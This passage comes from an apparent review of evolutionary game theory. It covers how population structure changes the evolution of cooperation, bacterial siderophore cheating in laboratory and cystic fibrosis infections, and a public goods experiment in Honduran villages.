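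The usual answer is that quantitative genetics, the theory of such traits, gives an equation of the same form, in which the trait changes at a rate equal to its heritable variance times the selection gradient. For a single trait, the two theories predict the same direction and the same resting points, but the speeds they predict can be very different. In the one-shot donation game with c = 0.1, a population whose heritable standard deviation stayed at 0.05 would go from full cooperation to full defection in 4,000 generations, compared with two million in the earlier example.

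The answer does not extend to branching. When two diverging types mate, they produce intermediate offspring, so a sexual population may remain at a singular strategy where an asexual one would split. Supporters of adaptive dynamics respond that individuals may evolve to prefer mates like themselves, which would allow the split. How easily such preferences evolve was also disputed.

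## Networks and groups: slowing or reversing the move toward defection

In all the games so far, a rare mutant meets almost only residents. That is reasonable if individuals mix freely, but offspring often stay close to their parents, so a mutant has relatives among its neighbours. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) traces this to the local effects of chance. If few individuals reproduce in each place and migration is restricted, neighbours come to share ancestors, and individuals of the same type meet more often.

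Suppose that a rare mutant with trait y plays the one-shot donation game against another mutant with probability r, and otherwise against a resident. It earns b(ry + (1 − r)x) − cy, while the residents still earn (b − c)x. Its invasion fitness is therefore

f(y, x) = (br − c)(y − x),

and the selection gradient is br − c instead of −c. Biologists know the condition br > c as Hamilton's rule. The expression also appeared in the repeated game, where r measured how readily a co-player returned help. Here the partner helps because it carries the same mutation.

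This calculation omits competition for space between relatives who live side by side. A helped neighbour may use its advantage to displace the helper.

### Two numbers for each population structure

Allen, Nowak and Dieckmann (2013), in *Adaptive dynamics with interaction structure*, derived a canonical equation that takes account of both effects. It uses a result that Corina Tarnita and colleagues had proved for games with two strategies, X and Y. Under weak selection, X is more likely to replace Y than Y is to replace X if

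S × (X against X) + (X against Y) > (Y against X) + S × (Y against Y),

where each bracket is the payoff of the first strategy against the second. The structure coefficient S depends on who meets whom and on how births and deaths follow from payoffs, but not on the game. In a large well-mixed population it is 1. If S is above 1, payoffs between players of the same type count for more, which favours cooperators.

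Let A(y, x) be the payoff of a player with trait y against a partner with trait x. The canonical equation with interaction structure is

dx/dt = Nₑ × (N − 1)/N × uv/A(x, x) × [own effect + w × partner effect], with w = (S − 1)/(S + 1).

The own effect is the rate at which a player's payoff rises with its own trait, and the partner effect is the rate at which the partner's payoff rises with that player's trait. Both are evaluated at the resident trait.

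| Factor | Meaning | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of individuals | Speed (and S, in small populations) |
| u | Rate at which each individual produces mutants | Speed |
| v | Variance of mutation size | Speed |
| A(x, x) | Payoff in a population of residents; dividing by it removes the units of payoff | Speed |
| Nₑ | Effective population size: how strongly an advantage raises a mutant's chance of taking over | Speed |
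| S | Structure coefficient | Speed, direction and endpoint |

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so it can't reverse the direction of evolution. Two well-mixed populations of size N show the difference between Nₑ and S. Nₑ is N/2 in a population where individuals die one at a time, and N in one where the whole generation is replaced at once. The second population evolves twice as fast, but both have the same S and settle in the same place.

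For a large population with S = 1, Nₑ = N/2 and a birth rate equal to payoff, the equation reduces to dx/dt = kg(x). In the donation game, the own effect is −c and the partner effect is b, so

dx/dt = k(wb − c),

where k now contains Nₑ in place of N/2. The gradient changes sign at

b/c = 1/w = (S + 1)/(S − 1).

If S is 1 or less, no benefit is large enough.

### The threshold in three kinds of population

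A well-mixed population has S = (N − 2)/N, so w = −1/(N − 1). This value of w produces the small term b/(N − 1) that was added to the cost in the one-shot game.

On a network where everyone has d neighbours and occupies an equivalent position, the outcome depends on the order of births and deaths. Under death–birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy; those with higher payoffs are more likely to succeed. The weight w is (N − 2d)/(d(N − 2)), or about 1/d in a large population, so cooperation rises if b/c exceeds d. Under birth–death updating, an individual reproduces with a probability that depends on its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. A cooperator that helps its neighbours therefore makes them more likely to replace it. This cancels the advantage of living among relatives, and S is the same as in a well-mixed population.

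Allen and colleagues also give the coefficients for a model in which individuals compete within groups and a full group occasionally splits and replaces another. With G groups of n individuals and no migration, S is 1 + (2G − 4)/n and the threshold is 1 + n/(G − 2), so many small groups favour cooperation more than a few large ones.

For 10,000 individuals, the formulas give:

| Population | S | w | Threshold b/c | k, relative to well-mixed |
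|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0.9998 | −0.0001 | None | 1 |
| Four neighbours, birth–death | 0.9998 | −0.0001 | None | 1 |
| Four neighbours, death–birth | 1.67 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 1 |
| Ring (two neighbours), death–birth | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 100 groups of 100 | 2.96 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 0.02 |

Evolution in the grouped population is slow because a mutant has to take over its own group before that group can take over the rest.

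For death–birth networks, the paper's list of examples gives the effective size as d², but its definition gives about N/2, the value used above. Allen, Sample and colleagues (2019) proved the underlying result in *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating*. If everyone's connections have the same total strength, a slight advantage raises a mutant's chance of taking over by as much as in a well-mixed population. On a star, where connections are unequal because one central individual is connected to all the others, the effect of a slight advantage is N/2 times weaker, so with 10,000 individuals, a trait that affects only its bearer would evolve 5,000 times more slowly.

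Cooperation therefore does not necessarily rise faster where the threshold is lower. If b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the gradient is 0.15 in the 100 groups and 0.025 on the four-neighbour network. But the network's rate factor is 50 times as large, so cooperation rises more than eight times as fast on the network. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) also warns that critical ratios are only part of the comparison between population structures.

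*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) shows how to compute the threshold for any network by solving linear equations for how long ago pairs of individuals shared an ancestor. If each individual has one partner and their tie is much stronger than their ties to others, the threshold approaches 1, so almost any cooperation that creates a net benefit can spread.

Small networks can differ sharply. In *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026), the largest values that S can approach are 2 on a ring of four (threshold 3), 5 on a ring of five (threshold 1.5) and 4/3 on a line of five (threshold 7). On a line of six or more, S has no upper limit.

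### Speed on each side of the threshold

Consider the four-neighbour network with death–birth updating and c = 0.1. With k = 0.000005, as in the earlier examples, the equation gives:

| b/c | Change in x per million generations | Generations between 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | 2 million |
| 3.6 | −0.05 | 10 million |
| 3.96 | −0.005 | 100 million |
| 4 | 0 | No limit |
| 4.04 | +0.005 | 100 million |
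| 4.4 | +0.05 | 10 million |
| 6 | +0.25 | 2 million |

In a well-mixed population, x falls by 0.5 per million generations in every row. At a ratio of 2, the network therefore halves the rate of decline, but cooperation still disappears. These figures round the threshold from 4.002 to 4 and omit the division by A(x, x), which would lengthen the times by 5% to 25% with a baseline payoff of 1.

The time to cross a distance D is D/(k|wb − c|), so halving the gap between wb and c doubles the time. As the gap shrinks, selection weakens equally at every level of cooperation, whereas in the five-player threshold game the delay was concentrated around x = 0.5. When wb = c, every x is a singular strategy and no mutant has an advantage.

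Drift would still move a real population. At b/c = 4, it would take the trait from 0.75 to 0.25 in about 500 million generations on average. At 3.96, where selection takes 100 million generations, drift alone typically shifts the trait by about 0.3 in that time, so populations would differ widely in how long they took.

### Curved benefits and repeated games

If a donor pays C(x) to provide B(x), cooperation rises where the ratio of slopes, B′(x)/C′(x), exceeds (S + 1)/(S − 1). Allen and colleagues use B(x) = 4x + 4x² and C(x) = x + x⁵/5 as an example. The ratio of slopes is 4 at x = 0, rises to 7.8 near x = 0.63 and then falls. This gives three outcomes:

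- If S is below about 1.29, cooperation disappears from any starting point.
- If S is between 1.29 and 1.67, there is a repelling singular strategy with a convergence stable one above it.
- If S is above 1.67, cooperation evolves even from nothing.

A five-by-five lattice with death–birth updating and a population divided into 19 groups of 75 individuals, without migration, both have S = 1.45. In both populations, cooperation falls to zero if it starts below 0.18 and settles at 1.07 if it starts above 0.18. The grouped population has 57 times as many individuals but evolves four times as fast.

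The equation can also give different singular strategies for games that share one in a well-mixed population. The two snowdrift games described earlier both led to an investment of 0.6. With w = 0.25, the gradient becomes 1.25B′(2x) − C′(x), and the singular strategy moves to 0.77 in the game that branched in a well-mixed population and to 0.86 in the other.

In the repeated donation game, reactive strategies still move on circles around tit-for-tat, but cooperation now rises when p − q exceeds (c − wb)/(b − wc) instead of c/b. With b/c = 2 and w = 0.25, this boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.29. The structure lets players be more forgiving, since the strategies (1, q) now resist similar mutants up to q = 0.71 instead of 0.5. It is still too weak to sustain unconditional cooperation, which would need b/c = 4.

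These results assume that the trait doesn't influence who meets whom or how individuals replace one another. If cooperators can choose their partners or move away from defectors, S may change as the trait evolves. The equation also can't predict branching, in which the population splits, because it uses a mutant's chance of taking over the whole population, while branching depends on the mutant's chance of becoming established alongside the residents.

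### Public goods on a network

Luo and colleagues calculated invasion fitness for players who share pots with their neighbours. Each player organises one game with all d neighbours and joins the games that the neighbours organise, so groups have n = d + 1 members. With death–birth updating, the selection gradient is proportional to

(n + 2)B′(nx) − nC′(x).

The marginal benefit is (n + 2)/n times as large on the network as in randomly formed groups. When the benefit is linear and each member receives b/n per unit invested, investment goes to its maximum if b/c is above n²/(n + 2) and to its minimum if it is below. For groups of five, the threshold is 3.57, compared with 5 in random groups.

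Allen and colleagues' equation gives the same threshold. A player with four neighbours takes part in five games and has 20 co-players, counting repeats. Eight of these are direct neighbours, with a weight of 1/4. The other 12 are two steps away and have a weight of zero because they compete for the same vacancies, which cancels the advantage of their relatedness. The average weight is therefore 1/10. The gradient is b/5 + (1/10)(4b/5) − c = 0.28b − c, which is zero at b/c = 3.57.

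With diminishing returns, B(s) = b(1 − exp(−βs)), investment can settle at

x = ln((n + 2)bβ/(nc))/(βn).

For n = 5, b = 10, c = 1 and β = 1, this is 0.53, compared with 0.46 in random groups. Similar mutants can't invade there.

An S-shaped benefit gives several outcomes. The following values come from Luo and colleagues' formula for groups of five with b/c = 2 and a steepness of 5. The threshold T is the total investment at which the benefit rises fastest:

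| Threshold T | Where investment goes |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | To 0.16 from any starting point |
| 2.5 | To zero from below 0.40, to 0.60 from above it |
| 4.8 | To zero from below 0.86, to the maximum from above it |

Luo and colleagues obtained the gradient with a pair approximation, which tracks the share of mutants in an infinite network and the probability that a mutant's neighbour is also a mutant, but ignores the arrangement of larger clusters. They calculated invasion fitness using the settled value of this probability, because it settles much faster than the share of mutants while mutants are rare. With four neighbours, the settled value is one third for a nearly neutral mutant. The weight on a neighbour's payoff is only one quarter, which again shows that clustering alone does not determine selection.

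The approximation neglects the many short loops in a lattice, so simulations on a lattice are a good test of it. On a 100 × 100 lattice, investment moved to the predicted end of its range when benefits were linear and gathered around the predicted intermediate level when returns diminished. With S-shaped benefits, populations that started on opposite sides of the repelling strategy went to different endpoints. The approximation therefore seems good enough to predict where populations on regular lattices settle. It has not yet been tested on networks where some players have many more neighbours than others.

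### Groups that play against their neighbours

In the group model above, defectors win within groups, but cooperative groups grow and split faster. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) removed this advantage by making the groups play a prisoner's dilemma too. Each group's strategy is the average cooperation of its members, and its payoff falls with its own cooperation and rises with that of its neighbours. If groups met at random, selection would favour defection both within and between groups.

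The simulations placed 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals on a ring. The benefit was 2.5, the cost was 1, and average cooperation started at about one half. Individuals mixed freely within their group, and those with higher payoffs reproduced faster. Each group took part in an average of one replacement per unit of time, in which one group split at random into two and a neighbouring group died out.

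Ispolatov and colleagues derived an approximate rate at which cooperation declines within a group, equal to selection strength times cost times the variance of cooperation among members. This has the form of the quantitative-genetic equation because each group contains many types at once. For example, if selection strength is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05, average cooperation falls by 0.25 in about 1,000 units of time. Group splitting has to create differences between groups fast enough for selection among groups to offset this loss.

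Whether it does so depends on the rule for replacing groups:

| How groups replace one another | Is cooperation maintained? |
|---|---|
| A high-payoff group splits and replaces a random neighbour | No, even without selection within groups |
| A low-payoff group dies and a random neighbour splits to replace it | No |
| A group splits and replaces its worse-performing neighbour | Yes, if selection within groups is not too strong |
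| A group dies and its better-performing neighbour splits to replace it | Yes, under similar conditions, but usually at a lower level |

The first rule fails to support cooperation for the same reason as birth–death updating among individuals. The most successful groups tend to have cooperative neighbours, so they mostly replace other cooperative groups. In the two rules that do support cooperation, selection compares neighbouring groups directly. Both still work when the first group in each replacement is chosen at random, and under the last rule random choice produces the most cooperation.

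Cooperation also survived on a 50 × 50 lattice of groups, averaging 0.59 and 0.51 for two strengths of selection within groups. The benefit was 4.5 times the cost, which is above the death–birth threshold of 4 for individuals on the lattice. The ratio of 2.5 used on the ring is also above the threshold there, which is 2. These thresholds do not strictly apply to the groups, because even a tiny payoff difference decides which neighbour wins. Repeating the simulations with ratios below 4 on the lattice and below 2 on the ring would be informative.

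The high averages on the lattice also depended on groups splitting very unevenly. The randomness parameter was 5, where 1 means that each individual joins either daughter group by coin toss. With coin-toss splitting on the ring, cooperation persisted at a lower level and only under weaker selection within groups. Every population began half cooperative, so the simulations show that group structure can maintain cooperation, but not that cooperation could evolve in a population that starts without it.

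## Measured populations: bacterial cheats, village experiments and human exploration

Lynn and colleagues grew *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in a chemostat. This bacterium infects burns and the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. When iron is scarce, its cells secrete pyoverdine, a molecule that binds iron and carries it into any nearby cell with the right receptor. Making pyoverdine uses a cell's resources, but its neighbours can also take up the iron, so secretion works like a contribution in a public goods game. A cheat is a mutant that makes little or no pyoverdine but still takes up what its neighbours make, and so outgrows them.

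Researchers can grow this species for hundreds of generations, measure how much pyoverdine single clones produce and find the mutations responsible. We can therefore check where a real cooperator's level of production settles and whether it gets there by small steps.

### Nine environments

Figueiredo, Wagner and Kümmerli (2021), in *Ecology drives the evolution of diverse siderophore-production strategies*, let bacterial populations evolve for 200 days (about 1,200 generations) at three levels each of iron and viscosity. A viscous medium keeps related cells and their secretions close together. The final analysis covered 16 populations per environment and 20 clones from each.

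In the terms used for structured populations, production should fall where wb is less than c. This is most likely where cells mix freely and iron is so scarce that each cell makes a lot of pyoverdine. Production fell in that environment and in no other:

| | Low viscosity | Intermediate viscosity | High viscosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low iron | Fell | No significant change | Rose |
| Intermediate iron | Rose | No significant change | Rose |
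| High iron | Rose | No significant change | No significant change |

The other results fit the theory less well. Production rose at low viscosity and stayed the same at intermediate viscosity, which should not happen if viscosity favours cooperation. In a well-mixed donation game, a lower cost should slow the decline but not reverse it.

Selection on another trait might explain this. Clones that made extra pyoverdine often had mutations in their quorum-sensing genes, which bacteria use to detect how dense their population is. If those mutations spread for some other reason, pyoverdine production would have risen as a side effect. A model of pyoverdine alone leaves out this effect, which the canonical equation for several traits includes through the covariances of the mutations. Overproducers grew no better by themselves than ordinary producers, so there is no direct evidence that the extra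 pyoverdine helped them.

Cheats never took over completely, even where production fell. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest this was because most cheats still made some pyoverdine, the species has other ways of obtaining iron, and the advantage of cheating can shrink as cheats become common.

### Most of the trait can go in one mutation

The worked examples for the donation game used mutations that change cooperation by about 0.01. The best-studied pyoverdine mutations have far larger effects. In *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Granato and Kümmerli (2017) examined two cheats from an earlier evolution experiment, each of which made less pyoverdine because of a single changed DNA letter. One change was in *pvdS*, the gene that switches on pyoverdine production, and that mutant made 9% of the normal amount. The other was in the DNA that controls *pvdS*,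 and that mutant made 35%. If normal production is 1, the mutations lowered it by 0.91 and 0.65.

The two strains then evolved for about 200 more generations, and some of their descendants lost most or all of the remaining production. This happened in 12 of the 360 clones tested from the first strain. All 12 came from low-iron environments, and 11 came from well-mixed ones, where a complete non-producer could exploit even the little pyoverdine that others still made. These clones went from full production to almost none in about two steps, compared with 80 in the worked example.

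Figueiredo and colleagues also found large effects. Of the 119 evolved clones they sequenced, 38 had mutations in the pyoverdine genes, and these produced on average 27% of the normal amount of pyoverdine.

Small mutations may occur as well, but they are hard to detect because a 1% difference is smaller than the variation between repeated measurements of the same clone. When Granato and Kümmerli retested 23 clones that had seemed unchanged, eight produced slightly but significantly less than their ancestor. None had a new mutation in *pvdS*, so the cause could be a mutation elsewhere or a change that isn't genetic. *Adaptation to public goods cheats in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports that producers that evolved alongside cheats for about 190 generations reduced their own production, partly through deletions in regulatory genes. A population's average production can therefore fall both because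 cheats spread and because producers make less.

### What large steps do to the predictions

Large mutations do not change the endpoint of the one-shot donation game, where contributing less is always advantageous, but they can change the endpoint of games with diminishing returns. In the stable snowdrift game, everyone ends up investing 0.6 if mutations are small, whereas all-or-nothing mutations produce the lasting mixture with 62% full investors. The average investment is almost the same in both cases, so we have to test single clones to tell them apart. A mixture of producers and non-producers is also weak evidence of evolutionary branching, because one disabling mutation can create it without gradual divergence.

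The effect on speed is much greater. Suppose every mutation in the earlier population of 10,000 abolishes cooperation, with the same cost of 0.1 and mutation probability of 0.00001. A successful mutant appears after about 100 generations and takes over in fewer than 200 more. During the takeover, average cooperation falls from 0.75 to 0.25 in 22 generations, compared with a million generations when mutations are small.

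With one large step, doubling the mutation probability halves the wait for the successful mutant but does not change the 22 generations, which depend only on the mutant's advantage.

### Infections that last for decades

Andersen, Ghoul and colleagues (2018), in *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation*, studied 551 bacterial samples from 64 Danish patients with cystic fibrosis. The work followed up their 2015 study of the same infections, which covered about 240 years of infection in total, according to Popular Science's *The Microbial Economics of Cheating in Cystic Fibrosis*. One collection followed young patients through their first ten years of infection. The other held samples, dating from 1972 to 2012, of two strains that had passed between patients.

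Non-producers appeared in 12 of 35 frequently sampled young patients, on average three years into the infection, or about 22,000 generations at Andersen and colleagues' doubling time for early infections. Across both collections, cheats appeared 14 times without taking over while sampling continued. In eight other cases, the researchers found no producers within a year of a non-producer's appearance, and in two lineages they never found a producer. Each sample contained only one to eight colonies, so the researchers may have missed some surviving producers.

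Complete loss is therefore common but not inevitable. The researchers followed 12 lineages of one strain for more than 30 years, and three of them kept producing pyoverdine. Thirty years is about 145,000 generations even at the slowest doubling time in the study.

In 25 of 45 lineages, some bacteria came to make at least 30% more pyoverdine than the first sample from that patient. Non-producers later appeared in a third of the lineages with such overproducers and in a fifth of those without. The numbers are small, but the difference is statistically significant. In the donation game, this pattern is easier to explain with large mutations than with small ones. A non-producer saves the whole cost of production, so its advantage grows with the amount its neighbours make. A mutant that makes less than its neighbours by a fixed amount, such as 1% of normal output, gains about the same however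 much they make, unless the cost curve gets steeper.

The bacteria might also have stopped making pyoverdine because it was no longer useful. *Building the microbiome in health and disease* suggests that secreted products may help bacteria remodel the lung early in an infection but have less value afterwards. Two findings favour cheating as the explanation. Non-producers lost the pyoverdine receptor only after the producers had gone. Mutations that increase a cell's uptake of iron from haem, which it does not share with other cells, also appeared almost only after pyoverdine had disappeared from the population (15 of 16 cases). Lineages that kept making pyoverdine did not acquire these mutations, even after decades in the lung.

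These findings come from patients, which matters because the laboratory evidence is narrow. "Optimised chronic infection models demonstrate that siderophore 'cheating' in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is context specific" reviewed 36 published experiments and found that two thirds used the same laboratory strain as the normal producer.

### Is the loss permanent?

If full defection is absorbing, cooperation should not return once lost. Granato and Kümmerli tested 720 clones from their two low-producing strains, including some from populations in conditions known to maintain cooperation. None had regained normal production.

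This is weaker evidence than it seems. They estimated that the original mutation should have reversed between 12 and 68 times at each iron level. But most reversals would have happened late in a day's growth, and each daily transfer carried over only about one cell in a thousand. We calculate from their population sizes that, on average, only about 0.1 newly reverted cells reached a fresh tube at low iron and 0.7 at high iron. Simple reversals therefore had little chance to spread, even if selection favoured them, though mutations in other genes could also have restored production.

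Quorum sensing, a different cooperative trait in the same species, has partly returned after being lost. *Identification of PilD mutants reveals the iterative social evolution in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes populations in which a mutation in one gene disabled quorum sensing, a mutation in a second gene partly restored it, and a mutation in a third reduced it again. Whether a population stays at a low level of cooperation once it gets there therefore depends on which mutations are available, as well as on the payoffs.

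### Has anyone tested the speed?

All these experiments are mainly about where populations settle. We can learn very little about speed from the 22,000 generations in patients without separate estimates of the population size, the mutation rate, the size of mutations and the cost, because the canonical equation could match almost any duration with a suitable rate factor. The earlier example took two million generations, but it would take about 22,000 with a rate factor 90 times as large.

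Harrison and Buckling (2011), in *Wider Access to Genotypic Space Facilitates Loss of Cooperation*, came closer to a test by varying the mutation rate. They grew six populations of a normal strain and six of a strain that mutates faster because its DNA repair is defective, all in low-iron medium for 30 days, or about 200 generations. In the high-mutation populations, cheats appeared earlier, spread faster and became dominant every time. In the normal populations, the number of cheats rose and fell.

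Earlier appearance fits both small and large mutations. Faster spread fits the canonical equation, but Harrison and Buckling attribute it to better cheats, which more mutations had apparently produced. When cheats made up half of the population, all 14 cheats from the normal strain did worse than the producers, whereas six of the 18 from the high-mutation strain did better. The experiment can't show whether small mutations also contributed, because the researchers selected only clones that made less than half the normal amount. They also didn't compare the speed of the decline with a prediction.

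The assumption of rare mutations is doubtful here too. The *pvdS* region has 666 DNA letters, each with a mutation probability of about one in a billion per cell division, so the region's mutation probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Granato and Kümmerli's low-iron cultures started each day with about 50,000 cells and went through ten generations. A common approximation multiplies these numbers to get an effective population size N of 500,000, for which the bound 1/(N ln N) is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The region's mutation probability is more than four times this bound, and nearly 30 times the bound for the high-iron cultures. Only some of these mutations change pyoverdine production, but production also depends on many other genes.

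A direct test could use strains with different mutation rates and measure how long average production takes to fall from 75% to 25%, which excludes the wait before the decline starts. Researchers would also have to sequence clones during the decline to find out whether it consisted of many small replacements or the spread of one or two disabling mutations.

### Ten rounds in Honduras

Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, applied adaptive dynamics to people. They recruited 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages and placed them in anonymous groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every player received 12 lempiras and chose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally. A player who contributed one lempira got 0.4 back and lost 0.6, whatever the others did. Players saw the group's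 result after each round but did not know how many rounds there would be.

If players cared only about money, the selection gradient would be −0.6 and contributions would fall to zero. The average fell only from just over 7 lempiras to about 6. Papamichalis and colleagues account for this by adding a personal satisfaction from giving, d√x, to the payoff from a contribution of x. The gradient becomes

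g(x) = −0.6 + d/(2√x),

which is zero at x = (d/1.2)². This level is convergence stable, because the satisfaction from giving one more lempira declines as contributions rise. If d is about 2.9, contributions settle at 5.75 lempiras. But some value of d would fit any stable level from 0 to 12, so the model predicts a particular level only if we can measure d independently.

The equation looks the same as for bacteria, but here it describes learning. Nobody is born or dies during a session. Players revise their own contributions after each round, so the speed no longer depends on mutation probability, population size or the survival of rare mutants. The gradient can still show which way players would adjust to increase their satisfaction, but we need a learning rate to calculate how fast they adjust per round.

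The adjustments were not small either. Contributions had a standard deviation of 3.5 lempiras and a correlation between one round and the next of 0.55 to 0.75, so a player's contribution typically changed by about 3 lempiras per round, a quarter of the permitted range.

Papamichalis and colleagues estimated from the data that players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more tended to give less. They call this level a "tipping point", but contributions tended to move toward it, whereas they would move away from a tipping point.

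The pattern may come from random fluctuations in giving rather than a stable level. Someone who happens to give an unusually large amount in one round will probably give less in the next, even without learning. Given the measured correlations and the slow decline of the average, such fluctuations alone would put the crossing at about 6 lempiras. The measured range is 5.50 to 6.01, so this explanation is hard to rule out.

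### Two paths, but perhaps not branching

The evidence for two paths is more direct. In a statistical model with two hidden states, players contributed an average of 4.1 lempiras in the low state and 9.1 in the high state. The chance of staying in the same state from one round to the next was 99% for the low state and 97% for the high state. Of the players who started above the first-round average, 69% also finished above it, compared with only 18% of those who started below it. A village had an even chance of finishing with high contributions if about 60% of its players started above 5.75 lempiras.

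However, the division is not very sharp. When the researchers sorted the players' complete histories into two groups, the "high" group included 276 people who started and ended below the first-round average.

Papamichalis and colleagues interpret the two paths as evolutionary branching. To get branching in their model, they assume that players dislike giving the same amount as their group gave in the previous round. If this dislike is strong enough, the stable level becomes a branching point.

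By one estimate from the village experiments, when the rest of the group gives one lempira more, a player gives about one lempira more in the next round. A simpler regression in the same paper finds almost no response. Neither result suggests that players try to differ from their group. If players do match their groups, each group could stay near the level where it started, which would produce lasting differences between groups without branching. Some players may also be more generous than others from the beginning.

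### How often people try something at random

Models of human behaviour often treat imitation as reproduction and random experimentation as mutation. In a 2010 experiment, Arne Traulsen and colleagues placed players on a virtual lattice and found that they changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume. This agrees with the view of Tkadlec and colleagues that people explore too often for the rare-mutation approximation to hold.

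The bound 1/(N ln N) shows how demanding that approximation is:

| Population | Bound per decision | Random choices per round, whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 20 players | 0.017 | 0.33 |
| 194 people, the average village network in Honduras | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 individuals | 0.00001 | 0.11 |

Even a group of 20 exploring at the bound would make only one random choice every three rounds, and the theory requires a rate well below this. Hardly any of the group's 200 decisions in a ten-round session could then be random. A session of that length can show that a rate of several percent is too high, but it can't measure such a low rate accurately.

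To estimate how often players explore, researchers have to separate exploration from other reasons for changing an action. A player who suddenly contributes nothing may be experimenting, copying someone, retaliating or making a mistake. The clearest cases are switches to an action that no co-player has used, because copying can't explain them. In Honduras, players saw only the group's result and could choose any amount from 0 to 12, so their changes don't give a direct estimate of the exploration rate.

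Exploration also differs from genetic mutation in how long it lasts. A person can defect for one round and return to cooperation in the next, whereas a mutant bacterium passes its change on to its descendants. Counting every brief trial as a mutation would therefore exaggerate the supply of lasting new strategies. To compare human exploration with the theory, researchers would need to record how often people try something new and how often they keep doing it.
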